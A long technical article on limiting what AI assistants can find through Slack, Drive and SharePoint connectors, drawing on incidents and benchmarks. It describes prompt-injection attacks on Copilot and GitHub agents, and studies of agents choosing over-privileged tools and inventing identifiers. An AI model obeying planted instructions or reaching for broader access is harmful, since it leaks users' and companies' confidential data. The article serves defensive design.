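Slack's search returns the messages that match a query, with a few surrounding messages if the application requests them. Slack's MCP server, which connects assistants such as Claude to Slack, also has a tool that can retrieve a channel's complete message history. Slack's guide to its search interface recommends searching for a useful conversation first, then fetching the full thread or more of the channel.

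Slack publishes the scopes and rate limits for these tools:

| Operation | Scopes | Calls per minute |
|---|---|---|
| List the user's channels | `channels:read` and three others for private conversations | 20+ |
| Search messages | `search:read.public` and three others for private conversations | Separate limits |
| Read a channel or thread | `channels:history` and three others for private conversations | 50+ |

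Slack therefore separates permissions that Google's Drive server combines. A company building its own assistant could grant the history scopes without the search or listing scopes, so the assistant reads only the channels someone points it to. It could also let the assistant search without reading full histories. With a ready-made assistant, the vendor chooses which scopes to request, and the company may have to accept them all or go without some of the assistant's features.

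Opening a channel by its identifier reveals far more than opening a file, because a single channel can contain years of conversation. If the assistant also has the listing tool, it doesn't need anyone to supply the identifiers. It can list Mara's channels, which by default includes archived ones, and read them one after another.

The published limits do little to slow this copying. If each call returns 100 messages (an assumed figure), 50 calls a minute retrieve 300,000 messages an hour. Mara's 40 channels might hold 20,000 messages each, or 800,000 in all, which the assistant could copy in 2 hours and 40 minutes. It could take less time, because the plus sign in "50+" suggests that Slack treats 50 calls a minute as a minimum allowance.

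### Limits on volume

Such a rate limit mainly keeps one application from overloading the service. Slack's limit of fifty calls a minute allows 72,000 a day. If Mara's assistant makes 300 calls on her busiest day, that is 240 times what she needs.

A company could set a tighter limit in software between the assistant and Slack. A limit of 300 calls a day would increase the time needed to copy the 800,000 messages from less than three hours to 27 days. Like a daily cap on searches, this gives a security team time to notice the copying, especially if an alert goes out whenever someone reaches the limit several days in a row. The limit would also hinder unusual but legitimate work. Mara, for example, would need somebody to raise hers before she could summarise a two-year project for an audit.

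Google uses volume limits partly for security. After launching tools for AI agents, it began changing its quotas for Gmail, Calendar and Drive on 1 May 2026. It said one of the risks it wanted to reduce was "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning data leaving Google's systems for someone else's.

The new quotas apply to new projects, Google's term for applications that developers register with it. Projects that used the interfaces in the preceding six months could keep their old quotas for at least 60 days. Google also planned to start charging later in 2026, after 90 days' notice, for use above a standard daily threshold, and to require a billing account from developers who ask for a higher quota. It expects fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard amount.

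A project-wide quota does little to limit any one user. Suppose an assistant's project serves 3,000 employees who each make 100 calls a day, so its quota has to allow at least 300,000 calls a day. An intruder with Mara's account could open all 5,000 files she can read while raising that day's total by less than 2%. A per-user limit would catch the intruder much sooner.

Charging for extra use gives developers a reason to avoid wasteful designs, such as an assistant that reads a whole folder to answer a question about one file. It deters theft less, because the developer, not the intruder, pays the bill. A vendor can also still copy data on a large scale if Google approves the higher quota and the vendor pays for it.

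### What each limit stops

These measures address different problems, and few help much with more than one. In the table, accidental discovery means Mara comes across the redundancy draft while asking about something else. Bulk copying means an intruder uses her account to collect everything it can reach, and a targeted search means someone looks specifically for salary data.

| Measure | Accidental discovery | Bulk copying | Targeted search |
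|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Prevents most of it | Hinders it | Blocks some routes |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Prevents most of it on chosen sites | Hinders it on chosen sites | Blocks some routes to chosen sites |
| Withholding Slack's private search scopes | Prevents it in private conversations | Little effect if the assistant can read histories | Blocks search of private conversations |
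| Slack's ban on unlisted apps | No effect | Keeps out some vendors | No effect through an approved app |
| Per-minute limits and project quotas | No effect | Slow it slightly | No effect |
| A daily limit for each user | Little effect | Slows it greatly | Little effect |

Microsoft's discovery limits work best against accidental exposure, which depends on search. Mara doesn't know the draft exists, so she has no reason to visit the personnel site or look for a link. Neither limit prevents a person who wants salary data from guessing which department holds it, opening that department's site in a browser and searching from there.

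An assistant may reach a file hidden from search by another route, even if nobody intends it to. *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) describes a small outside test in which an agent's searches missed a hidden file, but the agent then listed the site's files and summarised the hidden one. A discovery limit therefore hides files only from the tools it covers. Microsoft may be closing some of these routes. AdminDroid, which makes reporting software for Microsoft 365, lists four Graph addresses due for retirement in November 2026, including those for a user's recent files and for files shared with them.

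Volume limits, by contrast, work best against bulk copying. A company worried about both accidents and bulk copying needs a discovery limit on its sensitive sites and a daily limit for each user.

For the payroll site, Restricted Access Control is stronger than any discovery limit because it stops people outside an allowed group from opening the files. But the administrator has to know who belongs in that group, and companies often hide a site from search to postpone that decision.

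## Referring to items by identifier

The strictest connector would have no tools for listing or searching. It would open an item only when someone supplied the item's identifier, so Mara's assistant could never come across the redundancy draft by accident. But Mara knows the marketing plan by its title, not by the long string of letters and digits Google uses to identify it. To get that string, she has to find the file first, and people usually do that by browsing a folder or searching, which this connector can't do.

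So Mara does the search herself in her browser and pastes the link into the chat. This improves security because the other 24 results stay out of the model's context, so the model can't follow a hidden instruction in them or repeat a salary figure from them in a summary. But the search may be the part of the job she most wanted help with.

Mara receives some identifiers without searching, in a colleague's message, a calendar invitation or another document. If the assistant can read her messages, it receives these identifiers too, along with any that strangers send her. A connector that opens every identifier in the assistant's context would let an outsider choose which file it opens, much as the user at Tymshare chose the billing file. To prevent this, the connector has to distinguish identifiers that Mara typed from those the assistant found in something it read.

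### Titles, numbers and random identifiers

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) surveys documentation of tools that show assistants sequential ticket numbers, time-based identifiers, and identifiers with random parts. People mostly refer to items by title or link.

| Identifier | Example | Can people remember it? | Is it unique? | Can an outsider guess it? |
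|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Marketing Plan" | Yes, at least roughly | No | Often |
| Link | A web address copied from the browser | No, but they can copy it | Usually | Depends on the identifier inside it |
| Sequential number | Ticket 48213 | For a while | Within one system | Easily |
| Time-based identifier | The timestamp of a Slack message | No | Usually, within one system | Sometimes, if they know when the item was created |
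| Random identifier | A version 4 UUID | No | For practical purposes | No |

A UUID, or universally unique identifier, is a 128-bit number that programs usually write as 36 characters, including four hyphens. Version 4 UUIDs use four bits to mark the version and two to mark the format. The remaining 122 bits are random, which gives 2¹²², or about 5.3 × 10³⁶, possible identifiers.

Someone who knows that ticket 48213 exists can safely assume that 48212 does too. At ten requests a second, trying every number from 1 to 48213 takes about 80 minutes. Suppose instead that a service holds a billion items under version 4 UUIDs and an intruder tries a million a second. The average wait for the first hit is:

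5.3 × 10³⁶ / (10⁹ × 10⁶) = 5.3 × 10²¹ seconds, or about 170 trillion years

Time-based identifiers fall between these extremes. A version 7 UUID starts with the time of its creation, and Python 3.14 fills most of the rest with a 42-bit counter and 32 random bits. If an intruder has one such identifier and wants another that the same program made in the same millisecond, the time and the counter are predictable, which leaves 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. Trying them all at ten requests a second would take nearly 14 years, so the identifier is still hard to guess, though much easier than a fully random one.

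Identifiers can also reveal facts about a company. If Mara files ticket 48213 one Monday and ticket 48913 the next, she can infer that her colleagues filed about 700 tickets that week. A version 7 UUID reveals a record's creation time, even to someone who can't open the record, while a version 4 UUID reveals neither the creation time nor the number of records.

### How random identifiers leak

An intruder can't guess a random identifier but may find a copy of one, and people and programs copy identifiers all the time. Mara emails the plan's link to a supplier, who forwards it. Her browser stores the address in its history. Web servers and company networks often record the addresses people request, and support staff or an outside log-analysis firm may read those logs. Anyone who opens a project page can collect its links to other documents. The assistant's saved chats can also contain identifiers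 that its tools returned.

A connector can leak the identifier of a file that the user isn't allowed to open, as Google's search does with shortcuts. Even if all 122 bits of an identifier are random, a single log line that contains it exposes the whole identifier.

### Identifiers as names and as keys

The harm from a leaked identifier depends on whether the service also checks the requester's permission. Some identifiers only specify an item, as a street address specifies a house, and opening the item still requires permission. Others work like a key and give access to anyone who has them.

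Some Google Drive links only identify a file, while others also give access to it, and the two kinds can look the same. If Mara shares the plan only with her team, Google checks who is asking before it opens the plan. If she chooses the setting "Anyone on the Internet with this link", anyone who has the link can open the plan. According to Google's *Overview of desktop and mobile apps*, a program can read such a file with no user signed in.

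An administrator can remove one person's right to a named file without affecting anyone else's. When a link itself grants access, though, nobody has a list of the people who hold it, so shutting out one of them means disabling the link for everyone. Mara should therefore treat such a link like a password and avoid pasting it into a chat that she may later share.

Knowing a connector's address can be enough to gain access to it. In *MCP Connector*, a forum thread started by bastien, users of the online database Baserow discuss connecting it to Claude. The address they enter contains a secret string. One user tested the address from the command line and got back a list of seven tools, including one for deleting rows. The user mentioned no other password or token, so anyone who found the address in a screenshot or configuration file could probably have done the same.

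### When the service fails to check the item

If an identifier only names an item and does not grant access to it, the service has to check on every request that the caller is allowed to open that item. Programmers call this check object-level authorisation, and they call the flaw of omitting it broken object-level authorisation.

Suppose Mara's company has a helpdesk with a tool called `read_ticket`, and she asks for her own ticket, number 48213. The helpdesk checks that her token is genuine and that employees may use `read_ticket`, then returns the ticket. It doesn't check whether the ticket belongs to her, so if she asks for 48212 instead, she gets a colleague's complaint about their manager.

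Developers easily miss this flaw because the helpdesk's own pages show each employee only their own tickets, so it doesn't appear in normal use. A search function may filter its results correctly while the function that opens a ticket has no filter. Testing with two accounts makes the flaw easier to find. The tester creates a ticket with the first account and requests it with the second account's token. The helpdesk should refuse the request.

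With delegated access, Google or Microsoft does this check, but a connector with standing access or its own index has to do it itself. An assistant also makes the flaw easier to exploit, because a line hidden in one ticket could instruct it to read the previous thousand tickets, and the repetition would not stop it.

Replacing ticket numbers with random UUIDs would stop the assistant from finding tickets by trying one number after another, but any employee with a leaked identifier could still open that ticket. The helpdesk therefore needs to check that the user has permission to open a ticket, whichever kind of identifier it uses.

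Random identifiers do help with accidental errors, which the permission check can miss. If the model gets one digit of a ticket number wrong, it will probably request another real ticket, and the helpdesk will return it if Mara has the right to read it. A UUID with one wrong character almost certainly matches nothing, so the mistake produces an error instead of the wrong item.

### How well models handle opaque identifiers

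Language models have had trouble with the identifiers that are hardest to guess. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to leave technical identifiers such as UUIDs out of a tool's output unless the model needs them. Anthropic found that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting up from zero, "significantly improves Claude's precision in retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations", but the article gives no figures. It mentions Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model several generations old by late 2026, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

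AI models no longer have much trouble copying random strings. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly. They often failed on long runs of the same letter, stopping too early or too late, but identifiers rarely contain such runs.

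But each prompt in that test contained only one string. After a search, Mara's assistant may have 25 meaningless identifiers in its context and has to choose the one that belongs to the marketing plan. It can copy an identifier perfectly and still open the wrong file. Anthropic's advice addresses this problem of choosing, since a model is less likely to confuse "Marketing Plan" with "Site review" than one UUID with another.

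A model that has no identifier may make one up. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on 72 questions about six simulated workplaces, mostly factories. Users referred to items by names such as "the bonding station", which the database listed as `S4`. When the tool accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented one in 31 of the 72 calls (43%). Its inventions were usually plausible, such as `BOND-1`.

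Invented identifiers did the most harm when the database returned an empty result instead of an error. While developing the system, Chethan saw the assistant report that the bonding station had no faults and excellent quality, because the database had no records for the invented identifier `BOND-1`. The real station had the most faults on the line that week. Chethan attributes 27 empty results to invented identifiers in the text but counts them as separate calls in the accompanying table, so the experiment doesn't give a clear rate for these silent failures.

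When the tool accepted only identifiers from a fixed list, the model invented none. The design guarantees this for any model, whereas the 43% figure applies only to Qwen3-32B, which is far from the strongest model now available. But a fixed list shows the model every item it can refer to. That reveals little when the items are six workstations, but listing all 5,000 files that Mara can read would defeat the purpose of a connector without search.

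A connector without such a list should at least return an error when an identifier matches nothing. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of assistants on long tasks, found that every model tested made some calls that failed, and suggests that error messages may help models correct their next call. The error can still use the same wording for missing and forbidden items.

### When two things share a name

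Readable names cause the opposite problem, because several items can have the same or nearly the same name. In October 2026 the technology founder Shane Mac described how an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances and an itemised list of his spending in his company's Slack. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank Balances* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agent was a Grok Bot from SpaceXAI and that it posted under Mac's name.

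*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) summarises Business Insider's report of the case. Mac had given the agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to send a monthly report to him alone, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first run, although nobody had attacked it, the agent posted the report in a company channel called "Exec-team".

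The agent could post there because Mac had connected his work Slack to another of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, adds that the agents ran on one cloud computer. None of these accounts includes the agent's tool calls, so a confusion of names is the likely but unproven cause.

If Mac had specified the destination by its identifier when he set up the report, the agent would not have sent it to a channel with a similar name. Separate connections would have helped more, since an agent with no access to the company's Slack can't post there, whatever channel name it uses. Mac did limit the agent to read-only access to the bank, which protected his money but not the information about it.

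*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how assistants behave when a name matches two records. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks the assistant to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations are in that name. The assistant should ask which one the user means. The researchers varied what the search returned and counted how often the assistant cancelled a reservation without asking, or took the equivalent step in the other tasks. They tested 36 earlier models, then Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

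| What the search returned | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match, from a tool whose description states this limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were careful when the search result showed that a second record existed. When the search returned only the first match with no warning, they acted without asking nearly every time, and reading the result more closely could not have helped. Zhao and colleagues prove that an assistant will act without asking equally often with one record or two if everything it may read is the same in both cases. Telling it to be cautious makes it hesitate just as often when there is only one record as when there are two.

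A connector that returns only the best match can lead the assistant to summarise the wrong file, although it looks like the safest kind of search because it reveals only one title. If a user has two files called "Marketing Plan", the assistant will summarise whichever comes first and have no reason to mention the other. If the connector also returned the total number of matches, the assistant would know there was another file. The connector can do this safely by counting only the files the assistant may open.

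Most real lookup tools return enough results that two records with the same name would both appear. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to examine the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the connector and toolkit tools that cap their results, about two in five don't indicate when more records exist, but nearly all of those allow at least ten results.

In a test closer to real work, the researchers used tau-bench, in which an assistant serves simulated shop customers, and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one being served. The benchmark's lookup returns only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's records or charged their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

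Returning both customers reduced these errors to about 5%, but the models then read both profiles and disclosed the other customer's details in roughly a third of conversations. Masking the house numbers nearly eliminated the wrong changes, though the models often read out both street names for the customer to choose from. A fourth lookup returned nobody until the customer gave a matching street. By design, it prevented both wrong changes and leaks, as long as the customer knew their street and told the truth. The models completed 66.5% of tasks with this lookup, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

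### Five ways to find Mara's marketing plan

Mara types "Summarise the marketing plan". She can read this year's plan and last year's, and both are titled "Marketing Plan". Her connector has no general search, so it needs another way to match her words to one identifier.

| Method | What Mara has to do | What the model learns about other files |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted link | Find the plan in her browser and copy its link | Nothing |
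| Picker opened at the file | Supply the link and confirm in Google's window | Nothing |
| Short list of recent items | Choose from ten titles | Up to nine other titles, or none if only Mara sees the list |
| Name lookup in a permitted folder | Name the plan and perhaps answer a question | The titles of other matches in that folder |
| Temporary labels | Whatever the method that produced the list requires | The titles on the list, but no real identifiers |

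Pasting a link shows which of the two plans Mara means and needs no new tool. The connector extracts the identifier from the address and requests that file. Its token must still allow access to the file, so with `drive.file` she must also have picked the plan.

A picker can open directly at the file the user has named. Google (2024) announced the `setFileIds` method for cases such as a chat in which the user has already given an app a file's identifier. In the version for desktop and mobile apps, the app adds a `file_ids` value to the picker's address, and the picker shows only those files instead of everything in the user's Drive. Once the user confirms, the app gets access as it would through the ordinary picker.

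Confirming takes Mara a few seconds, but it gives her a chance to catch an injected request. If a line hidden in a document leads the assistant to ask for the salary file, Google's window will show her a file she never mentioned. If she reads the title before she clicks, she can see that something is wrong and cancel.

A list of ten recent items lets Mara choose the plan without going to the browser, provided she has used it lately. The ten titles are only 0.2% of the 5,000 files she can read, but they are unusually revealing. If she opened the redundancy draft yesterday, its title is probably among them. The connector should leave out content snippets and refuse requests for further pages, which would turn the short list into a full one. It can also show Mara the titles in an ordinary menu and pass only her choice to the model, so that the model doesn't receive the other nine.

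In a name lookup, the assistant sends a title and the connector searches for it in one folder that the company has approved, such as the marketing team's. An intruder who guesses every title in a folder of 40 files learns about only those 40. Searching one folder also helps avoid fake files. Anyone can create a file called "Marketing Plan" and share it with Mara, and a search of everything she can read might return it. If only her colleagues can add files to the folder, the lookup won't find an outsider's file.

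The lookup will find both plans. It could return both titles with their dates. The design in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) scores each record that could fit a name and has the assistant ask the user before acting if the match is unclear. The connector could also copy the street check and return no title until Mara supplies the year. For files she is allowed to read, returning both titles is simpler and does little harm. The stricter version makes more sense for customer records, or when the assistant will answer in a channel other people can read.

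Any method that shows the model a list can also use temporary labels. The connector labels this year's plan "1" and last year's plan "2", and stores their real identifiers in its own table. When the model asks for item 1, the connector looks up the real identifier and requests the file. This follows Anthropic's advice about numbers counting up from zero, and it keeps real identifiers out of the saved chat. If the connector accepts only labels it has issued in the same conversation, a hidden instruction can't use the salary file's real identifier to open it.

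Small numbers have the same weakness as ticket numbers, because writing 2 instead of 1 opens another real file. The connector can require the model to send the title and date with the label, and reject the call if they don't match. It should also continue the numbering from one list to the next. Otherwise a second search produces a new item 1, and a request for "item 1" could mean either file. Object-level authorisation applies to these tables too. Each table has to belong to one user's conversation, or a colleague's request for item 1 might open Mara's file.

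Anthropic describes a simpler option that leaves out identifiers. Its example is a Slack tool with "concise" and "detailed" settings. The concise response omits identifiers and takes 72 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The detailed one takes 206 and includes the identifiers needed for further calls, such as fetching the replies to a message. The model chooses the setting, so this saves space but doesn't keep the identifiers from an assistant that requests them, even if someone has misled it into doing so.

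### Approval screens without names

People also need names when they approve access. The Baserow thread began in 2026 with a complaint that the connector's permissions screen listed tables by identifier, without their names. With more than a few tables, bastien wrote, telling them apart becomes tedious and error-prone. Someone who means to approve table 4417 could tick 4471 and give the assistant the wrong data, and nothing on the screen would alert them. The screen also grouped permission to read with permission to change and delete, so the same mistake could let the assistant damage the wrong table.

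Baserow's staff replied that they planned to add table-level permissions, which their regular API already had, but that this was not a priority. In a later post, bastien was still worried that the connector could access the whole workspace.

An approval screen should show the item's name, location and owner rather than its identifier, which the request itself uses. The software has to fetch those details from the service that holds the item, because if the model supplies them, a hidden instruction could make it describe the payroll table to Mara as a list of office plants.

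## Whether the limits prevent leaks and attacks

Suppose a supplier emails Mara, and a line hidden in the email tells her assistant to find salary data and send it to an outside address. Whoever wrote the line can't see her files and doesn't know which of them lists salaries. The security argument for limiting a connector starts from this ignorance:

1. Someone who steers the assistant doesn't know where the valuable items are.
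2. To find them, the assistant has to list or search.
3. The connector refuses to list or search beyond a chosen set of items.
4. The loss is therefore no larger than that set.

If Mara's 5,000 files are spread evenly over her 120 sites, the two sites she needs for the marketing summary hold about 83. A connector that can search only those two sites exposes about 83 files instead of 5,000, even if nobody recognises the hidden line as an attack. Noyan makes a strict version of this argument in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, that an assistant can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever the attack.

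The strict version fits a selected-resource grant, because the service itself refuses every other file. A discovery limit leaves the assistant able to open files it can't find. Write *P* for the items the connector may list or search, and *K* for any others it will open because their identifiers reached the assistant some other way:

greatest possible loss = *P* ∪ *K*

Under a selected-resource grant, *K* is empty. Under a discovery limit it can be large.

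### Curiosity, injection and honest mistakes

Suppose Mara herself wants to know what her colleagues earn. She can still search the personnel site in her browser, so limiting the connector removes only the easiest route. That may deter idle curiosity, which was the issue in the dispute over administrators, but it won't stop a determined employee.

The argument is stronger for prompt injection. The attacker who wrote the hidden instruction has no account at the company, so they can reach its files only through the assistant. They usually don't know where the files are either, unless they are a former employee who remembers or a supplier who kept a link.

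But the attacker may not need the assistant to search for anything. If Mara asks for a summary of this week's budget emails, the assistant fetches the sensitive material for her, and the hidden line only has to redirect it. The same search may also bring that line into the model's context. Narrowing what the assistant can search therefore makes it less likely to read the line, unless outsiders can add items to the permitted set, and leaves less for the attacker to find if it does read it.

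An assistant can also retrieve too much by mistake, as when a question about the Leeds office turns up a draft about redundancies. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that data can escape without an attacker when a read tool puts a secret into the context and an ordinary message carries it out. As with discovery limits, the argument for limits is strongest here because nobody is trying to get round them.

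### Incidents in Copilot and GitHub

Two recent cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a user's mail, chats and files much as a connector does. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) reported three ways to steal data through Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't need to open it. When the victim made an ordinary request, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Data then left through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft patched the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks.

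Varonis, another security company, had found a similar problem in June. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool*, reports that Varonis combined three bugs into an attack that needed one click from the victim and put inbox, OneDrive and SharePoint data at risk. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, adds that the exposed data included company files and authentication codes. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes the theft only as something the flaw could have enabled.

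A limit on SharePoint search would have reduced what these attacks could reach there, but it would not have protected the inbox. People want to ask about their mail, so the assistant is nearly always allowed to access the inbox, and any stranger can send messages to it. Attackers also know to look there for authentication codes, because services routinely send them by email, which weakens the first step of the argument.

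A case on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, supports the argument better. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe it in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. An instruction planted in a public repository (a project's store of code) reportedly caused an assistant to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

An assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. With one common type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, and they work in every repository the user can reach. GitHub also offers read-only tokens limited to one repository. Such a token would have prevented the attack, because the assistant could not have opened the private repositories or published anything. But the same user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires permission to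 write code.

### Experiments that restrict tools

Researchers have tested least privilege for assistants mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions of them in which an attacker planted an instruction in the data the tools return. Researchers record whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether it followed the attacker's instruction.

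*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. The rules cover a tool's arguments as well as its name, so the system can allow messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task goes on. Separate software uses formal logic to check whether each change would give the assistant more freedom. If it would, somebody has to approve it. In the main test, the researchers approved all such changes automatically to imitate a careless user.

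*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools the assistant can use at each step. Read-only tools stay available as long as the assistant proposes nothing riskier. If it tries to call a tool that changes something, such as one that sends money, a second language model checks whether the call fits the task. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses 20 pairings of a banking task with an attack to test a gateway that has a strict list of permitted actions.

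| Study | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Betser and colleagues | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% |
| *aiAuthZ* | Two models current in mid-2026 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |

The arrows show the change from no defence to using the defence. The first two studies used the same model but got different attack rates without any defence, so readers can't use the table to rank the systems. AgenTRIM also raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.4% to 69.2%. The loss in the last row came from the strict list blocking one legitimate payment to a new payee.

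*Bounded Agents* (2026), by another team, reran Progent with handwritten rules and found similar security, with no successful attacks observed. Under attack, the assistant completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks.

These results provide little evidence about limits on data, because Progent and AgenTRIM left reading mostly unrestricted. Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout the AgentDojo test, and AgenTRIM classed all read-only tools as low risk. Iyer and Babu also put searching and reading in their lowest risk class in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026). They acknowledge that their method doesn't stop an injection from manipulating low-risk tools. Treating reading as low risk makes sense if the main danger is a payment or a deletion, but with a connector to company files, it is often that the assistant reads something it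 shouldn't.

Roughly 70% of the attacks that still succeeded against AgenTRIM used one planted instruction, which asked the assistant to visit a website. The assistant could do this with a read tool. Betser and colleagues planted the instruction in 21 Slack tasks, and it succeeded in about half of them. Only three to five attacks succeeded across all the other tasks. The researchers accept that reading can be high risk when the data is confidential, and a company can relabel the tools. But when the researchers labelled every tool high risk, the assistant completed far fewer tasks.

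Progent's rules can also limit data access. In one example, they let the assistant read only the 20 most recent emails. A company could use the same kind of rule to restrict searches to one folder, but the AgentDojo results don't measure how well that works.

### Whether newer models still need the limits

The zeros in the last row of the table are only weak evidence that newer models resist these attacks without help, because the sample is small. If the true success rate were 14%, 20 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

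AgentDojo's attacks are also old and fixed. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new ones tailored to the defence. The fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no defence, and a filter that looks for injected text stopped all of them. The new attacks got past the same filter 8.2% of the time. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Better models have therefore made simple attacks much less effective, but attackers who adapt to the defence can still succeed.

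*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more for the assistant to decide. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time for the most open requests and 13.9% for fully specified ones. The groups are small, but if the pattern holds for company files, pointing the assistant to a specific item would make attacks less likely to succeed, as well as limiting access. For example, an injected instruction would be less likely to work when the user asks the assistant to "summarise this file" than to "find out what is happening with marketing".

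### When the assistant chooses more access than it needs

A company might offer both a narrow tool and a broad one, and rely on the assistant to use the broad one only when necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants do this. Each of its 544 scenarios had a task and six simulated tools. All six could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. The first call to each of the other three failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

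The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the assistant used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In scenarios where the powerful tool exposed more data than necessary, the rates ranged from 1.0% to 54.5%.

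Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If a search of the marketing folder times out, Mara's assistant may likewise search everything she can read, even if retrying the folder search would have worked.

Telling assistants which tools are powerful makes them somewhat less likely to choose one unnecessarily. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios with eight models and labelled each tool with its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. In the best case, labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from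 18.8% to 51.1%, which means assistants still used one or failed in nearly half the scenarios.

Both studies tested models older than the best ones available in December 2026 and used scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often it happens at work. The results still show why a limit should not depend on the assistant choosing to obey it. If a company wants searches to stay in the marketing folder, it should withhold the broad search tool or enforce the folder restriction outside the model.

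### Sensitive data inside the permitted set

Limiting search does not protect the files an assistant can still search, and these may include the most valuable one. Mara's marketing plan might contain the price of an unannounced product. Blocking the other 4,917 files would not stop a competitor from stealing that price. The number of files an assistant can reach is therefore a poor measure of the harm an attack could do.

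Millstone and colleagues ran the closest available test of limits on data. The system they tested sits between an assistant and the services it calls. It can restrict which records the assistant receives, remove fields from those records, mask passwords and similar text, and block forbidden changes. The researchers work at Redpanda, which has built the system into its own product, though the experiment used a simplified version.

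The test had 71 tasks on imitations of Jira, which tracks projects, and ServiceNow, which handles support requests. Four models attempted the tasks, some of which involved an attacker. A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context, a protected value appeared in the answer, or the assistant made a forbidden change. All the figures below come from assistants that also had written rules for handling data.

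| | Rules only | Rules and the system |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that failed | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Requests fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |

When the researchers gave each group of related tasks equal weight, the system reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The fall in fulfilled requests overstates how much the system hinders ordinary users, because the policy required it to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. Only five tasks needed no intervention, and the assistants fulfilled 90% of those requests.

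The written rules were much less effective. They cut the share of answers that quoted a protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but mostly by getting the assistants to withhold data they had already read. Protected data still entered the context almost as often as before.

The researchers then added the protections one layer at a time for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Protection added | Trials without a failure |
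|---|---|
| Written rules only | 38.1% |
| Limits on which records come back | 46.7% |
| Removal of sensitive fields | 69.4% |
| Masking of fields and control of changes | 88.6% |
| Masking of sensitive text | 100.0% |

Limits on records are the closest equivalent to limits on listing and search, and here they contributed less than nine of the 62 points gained. That share depends on the tasks, many of which placed a secret inside a record the assistant was allowed to read. In a company whose secrets are mostly in separate files, limiting which files the assistant can read would achieve more. But the result suggests that a short list of allowed sites may not be enough protection.

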